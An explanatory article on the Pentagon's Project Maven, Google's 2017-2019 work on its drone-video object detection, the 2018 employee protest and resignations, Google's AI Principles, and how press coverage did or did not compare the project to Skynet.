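# The 2018 Google protest against Project Maven and the Skynet comparison

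## What Project Maven was and what Google built for it, 2017 to 2018

In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to their company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used computer vision to label objects in drone video. Google published its AI Principles, a set of rules for its AI work, and let the contract lapse in 2019. People sometimes retell the episode as a revolt against Skynet, the defence network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

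That retelling merges three different things. A decision-support system gives information or suggestions to a person, who decides what to do. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human action. Skynet is a machine that acts against the people who made it, and its horror is that they have lost control. An autonomous weapon may do exactly what its makers want, and people may object to it for that reason.

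The software Maven fielded in December 2017 was a decision-support tool. It performed object detection, drawing boxes around objects in an image and labeling them by class, such as "vehicle" or "person". Engineers could build the same component into an autonomous weapon, so the distinction between the two depends on what happens after the software detects an object.

Decision support can do harm even when a person has the last word. Breaking Defense (2017), reporting on Maven's launch, pointed out that whoever prepares the information and the options often makes much of the decision. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not guarantee a human decision before every shot. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Katrina Manson interpreted the policy as requiring something closer to supervision.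 Manson is a Bloomberg reporter whose book *Project Maven* came out in 2026.

### More video than anyone could watch

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded Maven on 26 April 2017 with the Department of Defense memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He wanted the team to turn the Pentagon's data into "actionable intelligence and insights at speed". Its first task was to "augment or automate" the processing of video from small and medium-altitude drones in the campaign against Islamic State, starting with object detection, classification and alerts. Work wanted the results added to existing military programmes in 90-day sprints, a very fast pace for the Pentagon.

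The memo responded to a shortage of people to watch drone footage. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that December, Allen (2017) reported that a team of analysts working around the clock got through only a fraction of the data from a single drone. Much of the work consisted of watching a screen, counting cars or people, and typing the totals into a spreadsheet or slide. Nobody looked at most of the footage. In her interview with The Verge, *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026), Manson said that analysts sometimes got through as little as 4% of it.

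More staff would not have closed a gap of that size. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Maven's director, called adding 1,000 analysts neither realistic nor feasible, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017). AIwire (2017) reported that he told an audience that November that the analysts he already had were staring at screens for 6 to 11 hours at a time. Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine intelligence officer who ran Maven day to day, hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. Even tripling the 4% figure would raise it to only 12%, and the rest would go unseen unless software looked at it first.

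Drone video also looked like a safe place to begin. Allen wrote that outside experts had advised the Pentagon to pick a narrow problem with plenty of data, where lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would not be disastrous. But he added that although counting cars is low-stakes, the same footage can help determine whether a person is taking part in hostilities, and so whether US forces may attack that person.

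Maven began with six people and cost about $70 million by Allen's account. Cukor had won Work over by demonstrating a model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object came into view. A colleague of his had paid a San Francisco startup $120,000 to train it on unclassified drone video. Kraus (2026) retells the story in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book.

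### From labelled images to boxes on a screen

The process starts with people, who go through images from drone video, mark each truck or person and record what it is. Allen reported that Maven's workers had labelled more than 150,000 images by December 2017 and that the team hoped to have a million by the end of January. Cukor told a conference in the summer of 2017 that there were 38 object classes, representing things the military needed to detect, above all in the fight against Islamic State. The Department of Defense published his remarks that July in *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*.

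Engineers then train a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, on the labelled images. For each image, a program compares the network's output with the human labels and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. Training requires so many images because a truck looks different from another altitude or angle, at another resolution, or in heavy traffic, and the network performs poorly on views missing from its training. The Pentagon had no computing infrastructure suited to this, so Maven's team built its own clusters of graphics processors.

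Once trained, the network processes the video one frame at a time. For each frame, a typical detector produces a list of candidate boxes, each with a class and a score, which roughly measures how well that patch of the image matches what the network learned in training. The software discards candidates that score below a threshold and draws the rest on the analyst's screen. Somebody has to choose that threshold, and raising it removes false boxes but also leaves more real objects unmarked.

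Shanahan described the finished display to reporters in December 2017, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). Maven's software drew boxes around objects in the video, classified them and tracked them. Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps program, then calculated each object's coordinates and placed it on a map, which analysts had previously done by hand. Analysts checked the software's labels and corrected any mistakes. Those corrections helped the developers improve the algorithm, which they updated six times in about eight days.

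Nothing in this chain could release a weapon. Cukor said in July 2017 that AI would not be selecting a target in combat "any time soon". But the chain's final output was the position of a vehicle or a person on a map, which is also what a targeting officer needs.

### The first deployment

The two published accounts of Maven's first weeks in the field seem to differ sharply. Reports at the time were favorable. Government Executive reported that the algorithms correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time within a few days, and about 80% of the time after little more than a week. Allen wrote of "strong praise" from the intelligence staff who used them.

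Manson's account, based on interviews with the people involved, is much rougher. She places the first deployment at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia. She told Hendrix that Maven's team chose the country partly because a failure there would upset fewer people and partly because one team member knew a commander there. Government Executive had put the trial at an undisclosed location in the Middle East. Both may be right, since *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, cites Manson in reporting that Maven's software arrived in Somalia and in Iraq and Syria in the same month.

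The first complaint in Somalia was that the boxes flickered. The software assessed each frame separately, so it might detect an object in one frame and miss it in the next. Even a hypothetical detector that found a truck in 80% of frames would flicker noticeably. In video that runs at 30 frames a second, the truck would have a box in about 24 frames each second and none in about 6. If the misses fell at random, the box would disappear roughly five times a second (30 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 4.8), usually for a single frame.

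One fix is to keep a box on screen through short gaps in detection. If the software in this example removes a box only after three misses in a row, the box disappears about once every five seconds. However, boxes then stay briefly over things that are no longer there.

The software also detected everything, wanted or not, and worked poorly with old military computer systems. Algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses, according to The Economist's review of the book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026). The special operators found the tool useless and disconnected it. "It may as well have been in a closet," Manson writes, as quoted by Kraus.

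Maven then sent someone familiar with monitoring drone feeds, who helped the analysts do their jobs, persuaded them to try again, and worked with them on details such as whether the marker should be a box or a solid blob. The shape mattered because a blob can cover whatever a man is carrying on his shoulder. Later, during a live raid, an algorithm flagged a person hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. Even sceptics on Maven's side began to change their minds. Manson adds that the software stayed "extremely shonky" for years.

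Even so, Kraus, citing the book, reports that the detections were wrong more than half the time. If the software drew 100 boxes, for example, at least 51 would be mistakes, and the analyst would have to check all 100 to find the correct ones. The figure does not measure how many real objects the software missed.

That figure is also compatible with the 80% from December 2017, depending on what the team was counting. If a scene holds 50 real vehicles and people and the software draws boxes around 40 of them, it has found 80% of what was there. If it also draws 60 boxes around rocks and shadows, 60% of its 100 boxes are wrong. Government Executive did not define "correctly", so the two figures may measure different things.

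A tool with that error rate can still be useful for alerting a human observer, since finding one person in the bushes may justify many false alarms. If the same tool controlled a weapon directly, it would fire mostly at false detections. In 2017, then, engineering as well as policy separated decision support from an autonomous weapon.

Whether Maven changed who died in Somalia is much harder to establish. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that Airwars counted 64 alleged US strikes there in the two years before December 2017 and 153 in the two years after, and that its minimum count of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79. That is about 0.39 deaths per strike before and 0.52 after. But shortly before the software arrived, President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes by designating part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and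 the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI. The figures support Shabibi's finding that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, but they do not show that Maven caused the rise, and operators who had disconnected the software were not using it to find targets.

### Google's subcontract

Cukor had wanted to work with Google from the beginning. He contacted DeepMind, the company's London laboratory, but got no reply. He then tried Google Brain, another of its research groups, and also made no headway. Manson told Hendrix that Google Cloud, the division that sells computing services, was looking for customers and took the work.

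Google won the contract in September 2017 and held it through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor, for an 18-month term ending in March 2019. The Intercept, which reported these terms in 2018, described the use of a go-between as an attempt to conceal the deal. It also reported that Google's executives spoke of a $9 million contract, while the company expected the work to eventually bring in $250 million a year.

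Both sums can be accurate, because the first is the price of a pilot and the second is a forecast. Over 18 months, $9 million comes to $6 million a year, so the company was hoping for about fortyfold growth. The forecast was also more than three times the $70 million that Allen gave as the price of the whole of Maven. Labelling drone video on Maven's 2017 budget could not have brought in that much, so Google must have been counting on a much larger programme or on other Pentagon work.

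Google publicly described its role in narrow terms. Conger and Cameron broke the story in Gizmodo on 6 March 2018 with *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. A Google spokesperson told them that the company was supplying programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning library, to help with object recognition on unclassified data. The spokesperson said the technology "flags images for human ...". Google confirmed its involvement to Fortune the same day (Vanian, 2018, *Defense Department Is Using Google’s AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance*).

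Anyone could download TensorFlow for free, so the statement left unclear what the Pentagon was paying for. Manson's reporting identifies two parts of the work. Google worked on the detection algorithms, which were meant to identify objects in drone feeds. They reached the field, and according to Kraus they supported Maven's work in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Cukor also wanted what Manson calls a "Google Earth for war", a digital map that would show each detection as a white dot. An operator would click on the dot, take the coordinate and target it, as Manson explained in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). Google left before delivering the map, and Cukor took the idea to Palantir, a data-analysis company.

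"Non-offensive" was a defensible description of what the code did, since it marked images and a person reviewed them, but it was misleading about what the Pentagon wanted the code for. Manson told The Verge in *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* that she asked someone whether Maven's backers had meant it to serve offensive strikes, and the person answered, "yeah, of course, it's not like we're doing it for kicks". This purpose was partly public in 2018, when The Intercept reported that the bidders' task was to help analysts interpret drone images so as to aim strikes against Islamic State better.

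### Aims beyond the drone feed

Manson makes the strongest claim about Maven's early purpose in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an extract from her book. She writes that Maven "ostensibly" existed to sort drone footage, but that Cukor and his backers wanted from the outset to use AI to target people and objects. Officials at the time said publicly that Maven had nothing to do with targeting. She also told Hendrix that the team was working from the start on translating captured enemy documents and on "edge" computing, which meant running the software on drones and perhaps on missiles. Work told Manson that, for him, AI had always been about pursuing autonomy, both in systems that find targets and match them to weapons and in machines that move across the front line on their own.

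Much of Kraus's evidence comes from what participants said years later, when Maven had become a celebrated targeting system and they had some reason to say that had been the plan all along. She wonders whether she was sometimes given a curated view. But a few remarks from 2017 support the same conclusion. In the Department of Defense's July account, Cukor said that people and computers would together "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects", which suggests that the project was meant to do more than relieve tired analysts.

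Government Executive reported one of these aims in December 2017, before the protest began. The Pentagon hoped eventually to put the algorithms on the drones themselves because, Shanahan said, forces in a future war might lose their link to the big computing centres in the United States. The possible use on missiles, and the intention from the outset to use the algorithms for targeting, became public only with Manson's reporting.

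A drone that runs detection software on board can still send its detections to an analyst, who decides, so moving the software onto the aircraft does not by itself make it an autonomous weapon. The move does remove a practical obstacle, because a drone that has lost its radio link can find a target only if it carries its own detector. Whether it may then fire without asking anyone depends on the rest of its design and on its commanders' orders.

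## The protest inside Google, February to June 2018

A few people at Google knew about Maven months before their colleagues. Laura Nolan, an engineer in Dublin who led a team working on Google's cloud infrastructure, heard of it in late 2017. A colleague told her that Google was going to build "air gapped" data centres, which have no connection to outside networks, to process classified information, and that her team would have to help. He gave Maven as the reason, she told Mozilla's Internet Health Report (2022). In March 2018, Google told the press that its work involved only unclassified data. That may have been true of the pilot, but by her account the company was already planning to process classified data.

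*Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven* (Reuters, 2018) described an internal email about a kickoff meeting in October 2017. In it, Patrick Shanahan, the deputy secretary of defense (not Jack Shanahan, who directed Maven), asked for "a built-in AI capability" in every future system the Pentagon fielded.

Most of the staff found out about Project Maven in late February 2018. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer, drew attention to it in an internal blog post, according to an account on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research centre. The news spread over an internal mailing list, and on 6 March Conger and Cameron published it in Gizmodo. They reported that some employees were outraged, while others thought the project raised ethical questions about how people develop and use machine learning.

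Executives told worried employees that Maven was defensive. *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019) describes a company-wide meeting in March 2018 at which an employee said she had left a job at the Pentagon to avoid contributing to military technology. She asked how she could let management know that this was not okay. Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, told her that being able to ask the question there was a powerful voice in itself. A group of organisers made sure that somebody asked about Maven at the meeting every week, and they counted the people who quit over it.

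### The letter to Sundar Pichai

Meredith Whittaker, who led Google's Open Research group, wrote a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. More than 3,100 colleagues, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed it by 4 April, when Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported on it in the New York Times in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*.

Global News printed the full text of the employees' letter in *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*. The letter is a few hundred words long and opens, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." The employees wanted Google to cancel Maven immediately and to adopt and enforce a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology". They did not define warfare technology, so it is unclear whether the ban would have covered something like a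 payroll system for the army.

Many of their reasons concerned Google's own interests and did not depend on any view about drone strikes. They wrote that the contract would "irreparably damage" Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent when the company was already struggling to keep the public's trust, and that it would put Google alongside Palantir, Raytheon and General Dynamics. They answered the argument that Microsoft and Amazon were also taking part by saying that Google's history, its motto "don't be evil" and its reach into the lives of billions of users set it apart.

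The employees also objected on moral grounds, writing, "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties." On this view, Google would share responsibility for whatever the Pentagon did with the software. The employees considered it unacceptable to help with military surveillance or "potentially lethal outcomes".

Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, had already assured staff that the technology would not "operate or fly drones" and would not be used to launch weapons. The employees granted that this ruled out a few direct applications, but replied that the Pentagon, as the customer, could easily use the software to help with both once it was delivered. They were right about the limits of her assurance, since Greene could speak for what Google's code did but not for what the Pentagon might later connect to it. She came close to conceding this in June, when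 she wrote in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* (Greene, 2018) that the company could not control all downstream uses of its technology.

The employees also objected to the surveillance itself. They called Maven a "customized AI surveillance engine" for "wide area motion imagery", video from cameras that can watch a whole town at once. That went beyond the small-drone footage used in Maven's first trials, but it fits what Laura Nolan remembers of the plans. She told the Internet Health Report that people discussed an interface that would let a user click on a house and see a timeline of its inhabitants' interactions.

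In the letter, the employees objected to how the Pentagon would use AI with Google's help. The letter contains nothing about machines escaping human control. The nearest phrase is "growing fears of biased and weaponized AI", which the employees mentioned to explain why the public's trust in Google was fragile.

### Google's defence

Google kept to its March arguments about human review and "non-offensive" use. In April, a spokesperson added that the technology was "intended to save lives" and to spare people highly tedious work, Gizmodo reported. In June, Greene repeated the claim about saving lives but didn't explain how the software would do so. The company also told staff that Maven used only open-source object-recognition software "available to any Google Cloud customer", according to a CNET report quoted in The Week's *Project Maven*.

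Gizmodo pointed out that if the software was free to all, Google could not take it away from the Pentagon by leaving the project. Google could still withdraw its engineers' help, which was the part the employees had some power over.

Cindy Cohn and Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an internet rights group, checked the word "non-offensive" against the public documents on Maven. They concluded that the software would flag people or objects for human review and that missile strikes on them would sometimes follow, according to AFP's *Google worker rebellion against military project grows* (2018).

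Some people at the company did not think the alarm was justified. A former employee told the Center for Public Integrity that colleagues "immediately heard drones" and quickly thought of automatic target recognition and targeted killing. The Center's sources said that Maven's algorithms helped analysts narrow their focus on potential targets but did not select targets or order strikes.

At a town hall in the second week of April, Greene told employees that Google was drafting a set of ethical principles and promised that it would not sign up for more work on Maven or similar projects without them. Fortune (2018) reported this, citing Defense One, a military news site. Google held three town halls on the ethics of AI, where speakers argued both for and against Maven. By the middle of May, the principles had still not appeared.

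### The resignations

On 14 May Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees were resigning over Maven. Some opposed any military work by Google. Others thought that people, not algorithms, should be responsible for classifying drone images, because the work was sensitive and could lead to someone's death. This was the closest the resigning employees came to complaining about machines taking over, and it concerned classifying images rather than deciding to fire.

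Several employees were at least as angry about how the company had behaved. They said executives had become less open about controversial decisions and less interested in hearing objections. One employee said that the ethical concerns "should have been addressed before we entered this contract". A few had other grievances, such as Google's sponsorship of the Conservative Political Action Conference. Another employee asked "why am I still here?" after realising that they could no longer recommend Google to anyone in good faith.

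Laura Nolan also quit. She told Kowitt that Google had been presenting itself as a happy company that organised information while it built "several steps toward killer drones flying around". She has since campaigned against "killer robots", by which she means autonomous weapons. She feared that governments would build and use them, not that the weapons would turn on their makers.

### The academics' letter

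Academics published their own open letter on the day the resignations were reported. Peter Asaro, Lucy Suchman and Lilly Irani, a former Google employee, helped write it, and more than 90 people had signed it that day, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*. By 25 June it had 1,179 signatories, according to *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, the version of the letter on the website of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Terry Winograd, who had been Google co-founder Larry Page's graduate adviser.

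The academics supported the employees but focused more on targeted killing than on Google's brand. In a "signature strike", US forces attack people whose pattern of behaviour, seen from the air, suggests that they are militants, even if their identities are unknown. The academics questioned whether such strikes were legal and objected that officials had counted all adult men in an area as militants. They argued that better image analysis would not solve this. Even if software labelled a man a "person" with perfect accuracy, the mistake would still lie in the rule used to classify him as a fighter.

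Their other main argument concerned autonomous weapons. They argued that commanders would be tempted to reduce or drop human review as they came to see the algorithms as reliable. The Pentagon already planned to put image analysis on the drones themselves, including armed ones, and from there, they argued, it was "just a short step" to authorising drones to kill without human supervision.

"Short" was an exaggeration in 2018, when Maven's detector was wrong more often than right, according to Manson's book. But the academics were predicting what would happen once the software improved, so early error rates do not refute them. Even in this scenario, commanders give up control deliberately because they trust the software, rather than losing it to a machine.

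The academics also worried that Google might combine its users' personal data with military surveillance, though they gave no evidence that it was doing so. Like the employees, they demanded that Google end the contract and renounce military technology. They therefore also demanded that it keep personal data out of military operations, and that it support an international ban on autonomous weapons.

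### The decision not to renew

On Friday 1 June, Greene told Google Cloud staff at their weekly meeting, "Weather Report", that Google would not seek another Maven contract when the current one expired. According to Gizmodo's report of the meeting, which Slashdot quoted in *Google Plans Not To Renew its Contract for Project Maven*, she said the company would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for it.

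Employees had demanded that Google cancel the contract, but Greene refused on 7 June, writing that "Google Cloud honors its contracts." The work continued for about nine more months, although people often say that Google cancelled the contract. The Associated Press' *Reports* (2018) gave the end of 2019 as the expiry date, but Reuters and The Intercept both reported March 2019, which fits the 18-month term. People who knew of the decision told The Intercept that Google did not promise on 1 June to turn down other military AI contracts.

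### The AI Principles of 7 June

Google published its AI Principles six days after Greene's announcement. The company set out seven general objectives and listed applications for which it would not design or deploy AI. It ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury ...", as well as "technologies that gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". It also ruled out technologies whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and those likely to cause overall harm. But Google would go ahead despite a material risk of harm if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

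The company said in the same document that it would continue to work with the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. These commitments fell far short of the ban on ever building "warfare technology" that employees had asked for.

The rules probably would not have excluded Maven itself. Google could argue that the principal purpose of a tool for labelling vehicles is analysis, even if a strike sometimes follows, and that the tool does not "directly" facilitate injury. Greene wrote that the company would complete its remaining Maven work in a way consistent with the principles, so she evidently thought at least some of it was compatible with them.

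The principles were the last straw for Laura Nolan. She told the Internet Health Report that a weapon is only "the tip of the spear", with a great deal of surveillance and analysis behind it, and that this was the part that interested Google. She also thought the surveillance clause was empty, because no treaty or common rule defines the "internationally accepted norms". She overstates this a little, since human-rights treaties protect privacy in general terms, but none specifies what a drone may film or how long an army may track a household.

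In one of the seven objectives, Google promised that its AI would be subject to "appropriate human direction and control". Like the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", this wording does not specify how much control is required.

### How many people protested

The published signature counts differ mainly because the petition kept growing. It had more than 3,100 names on 4 April, nearly 4,000 when Gizmodo reported the resignations, and more than 4,600 by 1 June, according to Reuters. Kowitt gives a final figure of nearly 5,000, as does Tarnoff (2018) in *Tech Workers Versus the Pentagon*. Some writers wrongly attach a later count to an earlier date, as Castelino (2018) does in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* by putting about 4,000 signatures in April. Beatrice Nolan's 2026 Fortune article, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, understates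 the number as "hundreds" in one paragraph but gives "thousands" in another.

The number of resignations is less certain. The safest figure is Reuters's "at least 13" by 1 June, which agrees with Gizmodo's "about a dozen". Tarnoff wrote of "dozens", as did Privacy International in *Google employees resign to protest work for US military*. Privacy International's summary otherwise follows Gizmodo's report closely, so it probably miscopied "a dozen" as "dozens". Tarnoff's figure may have a better basis, because he had interviewed an organiser and the organisers kept a tally. Resignations certainly continued after Gizmodo's May report, since Laura Nolan quit over principles that Google published in June.

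Even at 5,000, the signatories made up only about 5% of a workforce of about 100,000. Pichai later played down their influence. "We don't run the company by referendum," he said at a conference that year, explaining that he had listened to the people building AI. But many of Google's top AI researchers had objected too, worried that Maven was a first step towards using the technology in advanced weapons, according to Wakabayashi and Shane (2018), in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*. Google competes hard for such researchers, so it had reason to heed them however few they were, and employees had warned Pichai that Maven would hurt its ability to compete for talent.

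### The November walkout

The Google walkout of 1 November 2018 was much larger than the Maven protest and had a different cause, though some accounts treat it as part of that protest. More than 20,000 employees and contractors in 50 cities took part. The New York Times had reported that Google paid Andy Rubin, a co-founder of Android, $90 million when he left, although it knew of a sexual misconduct allegation against him. Rubin disputed the report. *More Than 20,000 Google Employees Participated in Walkout Over Sexual Harassment Policy* (Segarra, 2018) lists the protesters' demands, none of which concerned military work. They included an end to forced arbitration in harassment cases, equal pay and an employee representative on the board. Whittaker helped organise both protests, and Kowitt found that people in both resented decisions that executives had made in secret.

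## How the press told the story and where Skynet came in

Reporters mostly covered the protest as a dispute about drones, targeting and Google's ethics, and they rarely compared Maven to Skynet. A search of the 2018 coverage found four pieces that mention Skynet. Three of those report the same question, which a journalist asked an Air Force general after Google had decided to leave the project. Another three pieces mention the Terminator. No major newspaper seems to have put either name in a headline about the protest. The search misses television and social media, where people may have made the comparison more freely.

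### Drones, targeting and "don't be evil"

The earliest reports were sober. Conger and Cameron reported in Gizmodo that Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and Vanian gave trucks as an example of what the software would identify. A month later, Shane and Wakabayashi wrote that the programme interpreted video and "could be used to improve the targeting of drone strikes", which was close to what the employees feared. Headlines were equally plain when people began to resign, as in Gray's *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (2018) and Common Dreams' *A Dozen Google Employees Resign Over Pentagon Drone Contract* (2018).

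The software ran on the ground, but some short descriptions implied that the drones themselves did the recognising. AFP wrote of making drones "better at recognizing what they are monitoring", and KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, wrote of helping them distinguish between people and objects.

Journalists looking for a cultural reference usually chose Google's old motto, "don't be evil", which the employees had also quoted. The Intercept used it, and so did Harshaw (2018) in *Relax, Google, the Robot Army Isn't Here Yet*. CNNMoney's *Big Tech's Next Problem* (2018) instead used Big Brother, the all-seeing ruler in George Orwell's *1984*. Big Brother fits the employees' complaint about surveillance much better than Skynet does.

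Two headlines contained a more serious error than any Skynet joke, because readers can recognise the joke as an exaggeration but have no such warning about a news headline. The Independent's headline for *Google workers resign in protest* (Cuthbertson, 2018) called Maven an "autonomous weapons project". The headline of *Thousands of Google employees are worried* (Cassella, 2018) said staff were worried that Google would help create autonomous weapons. But Maven's software marked images for a person to review, and the employees' letter opposed warfare technology of every kind. The Independent may have confused two demands by the academics, who wanted Google to leave Maven and also to support a ban on autonomous weapons.

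Castelino was more careful, calling Google's decision the latest chapter in the debate about "killer robots". This connected Maven to that debate without saying that the project was an autonomous weapon.

### Jokes and "Terminator-style" drones

Futurism made the most direct comparison to Skynet. In an April 2018 article about the employees' letter, its writer considered what might happen if the military took over more of Google's technology, imagined armed autonomous drones equipped with private data and a sophisticated AI, and joked that "this is basically how SkyNet starts". The writer also included Google's denial that it was building an autonomous weapon, and acknowledged that better object identification might, in theory, reduce civilian casualties.

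Under the label "Worst killer robots ever", a writer at The Next Web (2018) instead jokingly suggested that Google had angered its staff merely by teaching the military to use open-source software. In *As AI Goes to War, Debate Over Regulation Must Heat Up*, published in Fortune's daily newsletter, Pressman (2018) wondered whether the future of AI should bring to mind Arnold Schwarzenegger's Terminator or the computer voice from *Star Trek*. He then turned to his main subject, whether technology companies could police themselves.

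A few sites made the Terminator comparison seriously. RT, the Russian state broadcaster, published *All-Seeing Eye* (2018) within hours of Gizmodo's first report. It described the contract as "reinvigorating fears of a Terminator-style apocalyptic scenario" and said that Google would help improve bombing accuracy for "autonomous drones". RT cited The Intercept for its account of the project's aims, but its March article left out the drone analysts and called the drones autonomous. The Intercept had described the aim as helping those analysts interpret images to target strikes better, according to a passage RT quoted a month later.

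The claim grew as other sites repeated it. *Google Officially Partners With Pentagon to Create Terminator-Style AI Drones*, published by the conservative American site The Hayride, shares much of its wording with RT's story. It also quotes another website, the Free Thought Project, which claimed Google was creating "an autonomous drone fleet". The Hayride's writer concluded that an AI drone would determine "who, where, and when to bomb", though nothing in the contract supported that.

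RT and The Hayride both applied the Terminator label to the contract, but even they did not describe a revolt against Skynet. RT mentioned in one sentence near the end that some employees were outraged, and The Hayride did not mention the employees at all. RT's story ran a month before the New York Times reported the letter.

RT covered the protest in April in *'Disaster for humanity'* (2018). The apocalyptic-sounding phrase in the headline came from Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons. He argued that if Google's image recognition became very good, the military would stop using human operators and let drones find and kill targets on their own. The academics made the same argument about commanders who come to trust the software, and it does not involve a machine turning on its makers.

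Some later writers have merged the two stories. An opinion piece on MR Online linked Maven to "Skynet-style weapons" and said Google started the programme in 2018, although Robert Work had founded it at the Pentagon a year earlier. More mainstream retellings stay closer to what happened. In May 2026, for example, Nolan called the protest an "employee revolt" that had forced Google to back off from military contracts.

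### The question to General Holmes

The best-documented use of the word "Skynet" was on 28 June 2018, four weeks after Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It came up at a breakfast between General Mike Holmes, who led the Air Force's Air Combat Command, and the Defense Writers Group, a forum for military reporters. Jeff Schogol described the exchange in Task & Purpose's *This Is Not How 'Skynet' Begins, Air Force Says*.

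Holmes first explained how airmen were training software to watch drone video. He compared the training to a three-year-old learning to pick out the green things on an iPad, with someone confirming or correcting each choice.

Schogol wrote that because Hollywood had been warning for decades that AI would go rogue, Task & Purpose asked Holmes whether Maven was the first step toward Skynet. "I certainly hope not," Holmes replied. He added that machines had beaten experts at chess and Go but were far less effective without experienced human operators. He said he understood the views of the people at Google, and that Americans would have to work through how comfortable they were with such technologies.

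Holmes then brought up Skynet himself, saying he was "not worried yet about AOC Pathfinder taking over as Skynet". AOC Pathfinder was an Air Force project to write software quickly for its operations centres. The software was meant partly to reduce the time needed to develop targets. His joke dismissed a machine takeover, but the project he named raised the employees' actual concern about how far software would help the military decide whom to strike.

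Work had addressed that concern more directly two days earlier. According to Defense One's *Project Maven Is Just the Beginning of the Military's Use of AI* (2018), he asked what employees who feared the technology might take lives would say if it instead saved 500 American or allied lives. This is a substantive reply to the protesters, but Work offered no evidence that Maven would save that many.

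Other journalists treated the Skynet question as a curiosity. Defense One put it in the last sentence of its report on the breakfast. Axios' *Military needs AI help from companies like Google* put it in a postscript, which turned the general's hope into a statement that Maven "probably" wasn't the first step toward Skynet. *General James M. Holmes, Commander Air Combat Command*, a page by the event's host, George Washington University, lists eight stories from the event. Five are about the crash of a light attack aircraft, one is about Maven, and none has Skynet in its headline.

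People who wanted to calm the public had been using the comparison for longer. Allen wrote in CNN's *The Pentagon is using AI to fight ISIS* (2017), two months before most Google employees had heard of Maven, that the system was "nothing like" Skynet. He explained that it had only narrow intelligence, so it could monitor drone video but do nothing else. He was right about the software, but a system that can only find people in drone video can still help to kill them.

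Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who had just published a book on autonomous weapons, gave a similar correction in June 2018. He told Harshaw that Maven was essentially meant to process drone imagery better "so the people can understand it". He said the public associates drones with strikes, but they are mostly used to watch and follow people and to map terrorist networks. His description of Maven was accurate in 2018, and it rebuts the idea that Google was building a robot army. But it doesn't resolve the employees' complaint, because they objected to the surveillance as well as the strikes.

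### What Google and the Pentagon feared from the press

Google's executives worried about press coverage of Project Maven long before there was any. On 30 May 2018 the New York Times published some of their emails in *How a Pentagon Contract Became an Identity Crisis for Google*, by Scott Shane, Cade Metz and Daisuke Wakabayashi. Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, had urged colleagues to avoid any mention of AI when they publicised the contract. She called the subject "red meat", as Business Insider also reported. In a passage Pressman quoted, she said she did not know what would happen if the media took up the theme that Google was "secretly building AI weapons or AI technologies to enable weapons".

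Li was worried about a story of corporate secrecy and weapons. Google had kept quiet about the contract before Gizmodo revealed it, so the secrecy part of that story was true. The emails then gave the press a second story about concealment, two days before Greene told her staff that Google would not seek another contract.

The same New York Times article reported that Greene, Whittaker and Vint Cerf, a Google vice president and internet pioneer, debated Maven three times in one day so that staff in different regions could watch. According to the extract in Boing Boing's *Leaked memos reveal the deep divisions within Google over Pentagon contract* (2018), Greene insisted that the AI was not for offensive purposes. Whittaker replied that offensive and non-offensive uses were difficult to separate, and neither position depended on a machine escaping control.

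Jill Aitoro, the editor of Defense News, argued in C4ISRNET's *Clash of cultures?* that this silence had helped the protesters. The employees had ended up "owning the message", she wrote, because the Pentagon does not discuss such programmes and Google probably followed its lead. She thought Google or the Pentagon could have presented Maven as a way to give commanders better information before a strike. An internal memo sent to about 50 defence officials on the day of Holmes's breakfast gave a similar warning: "We have stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative." The Center for Public Integrity reported that the Pentagon then tried to build a new public image for its AI work, starting with humanitarian missions.

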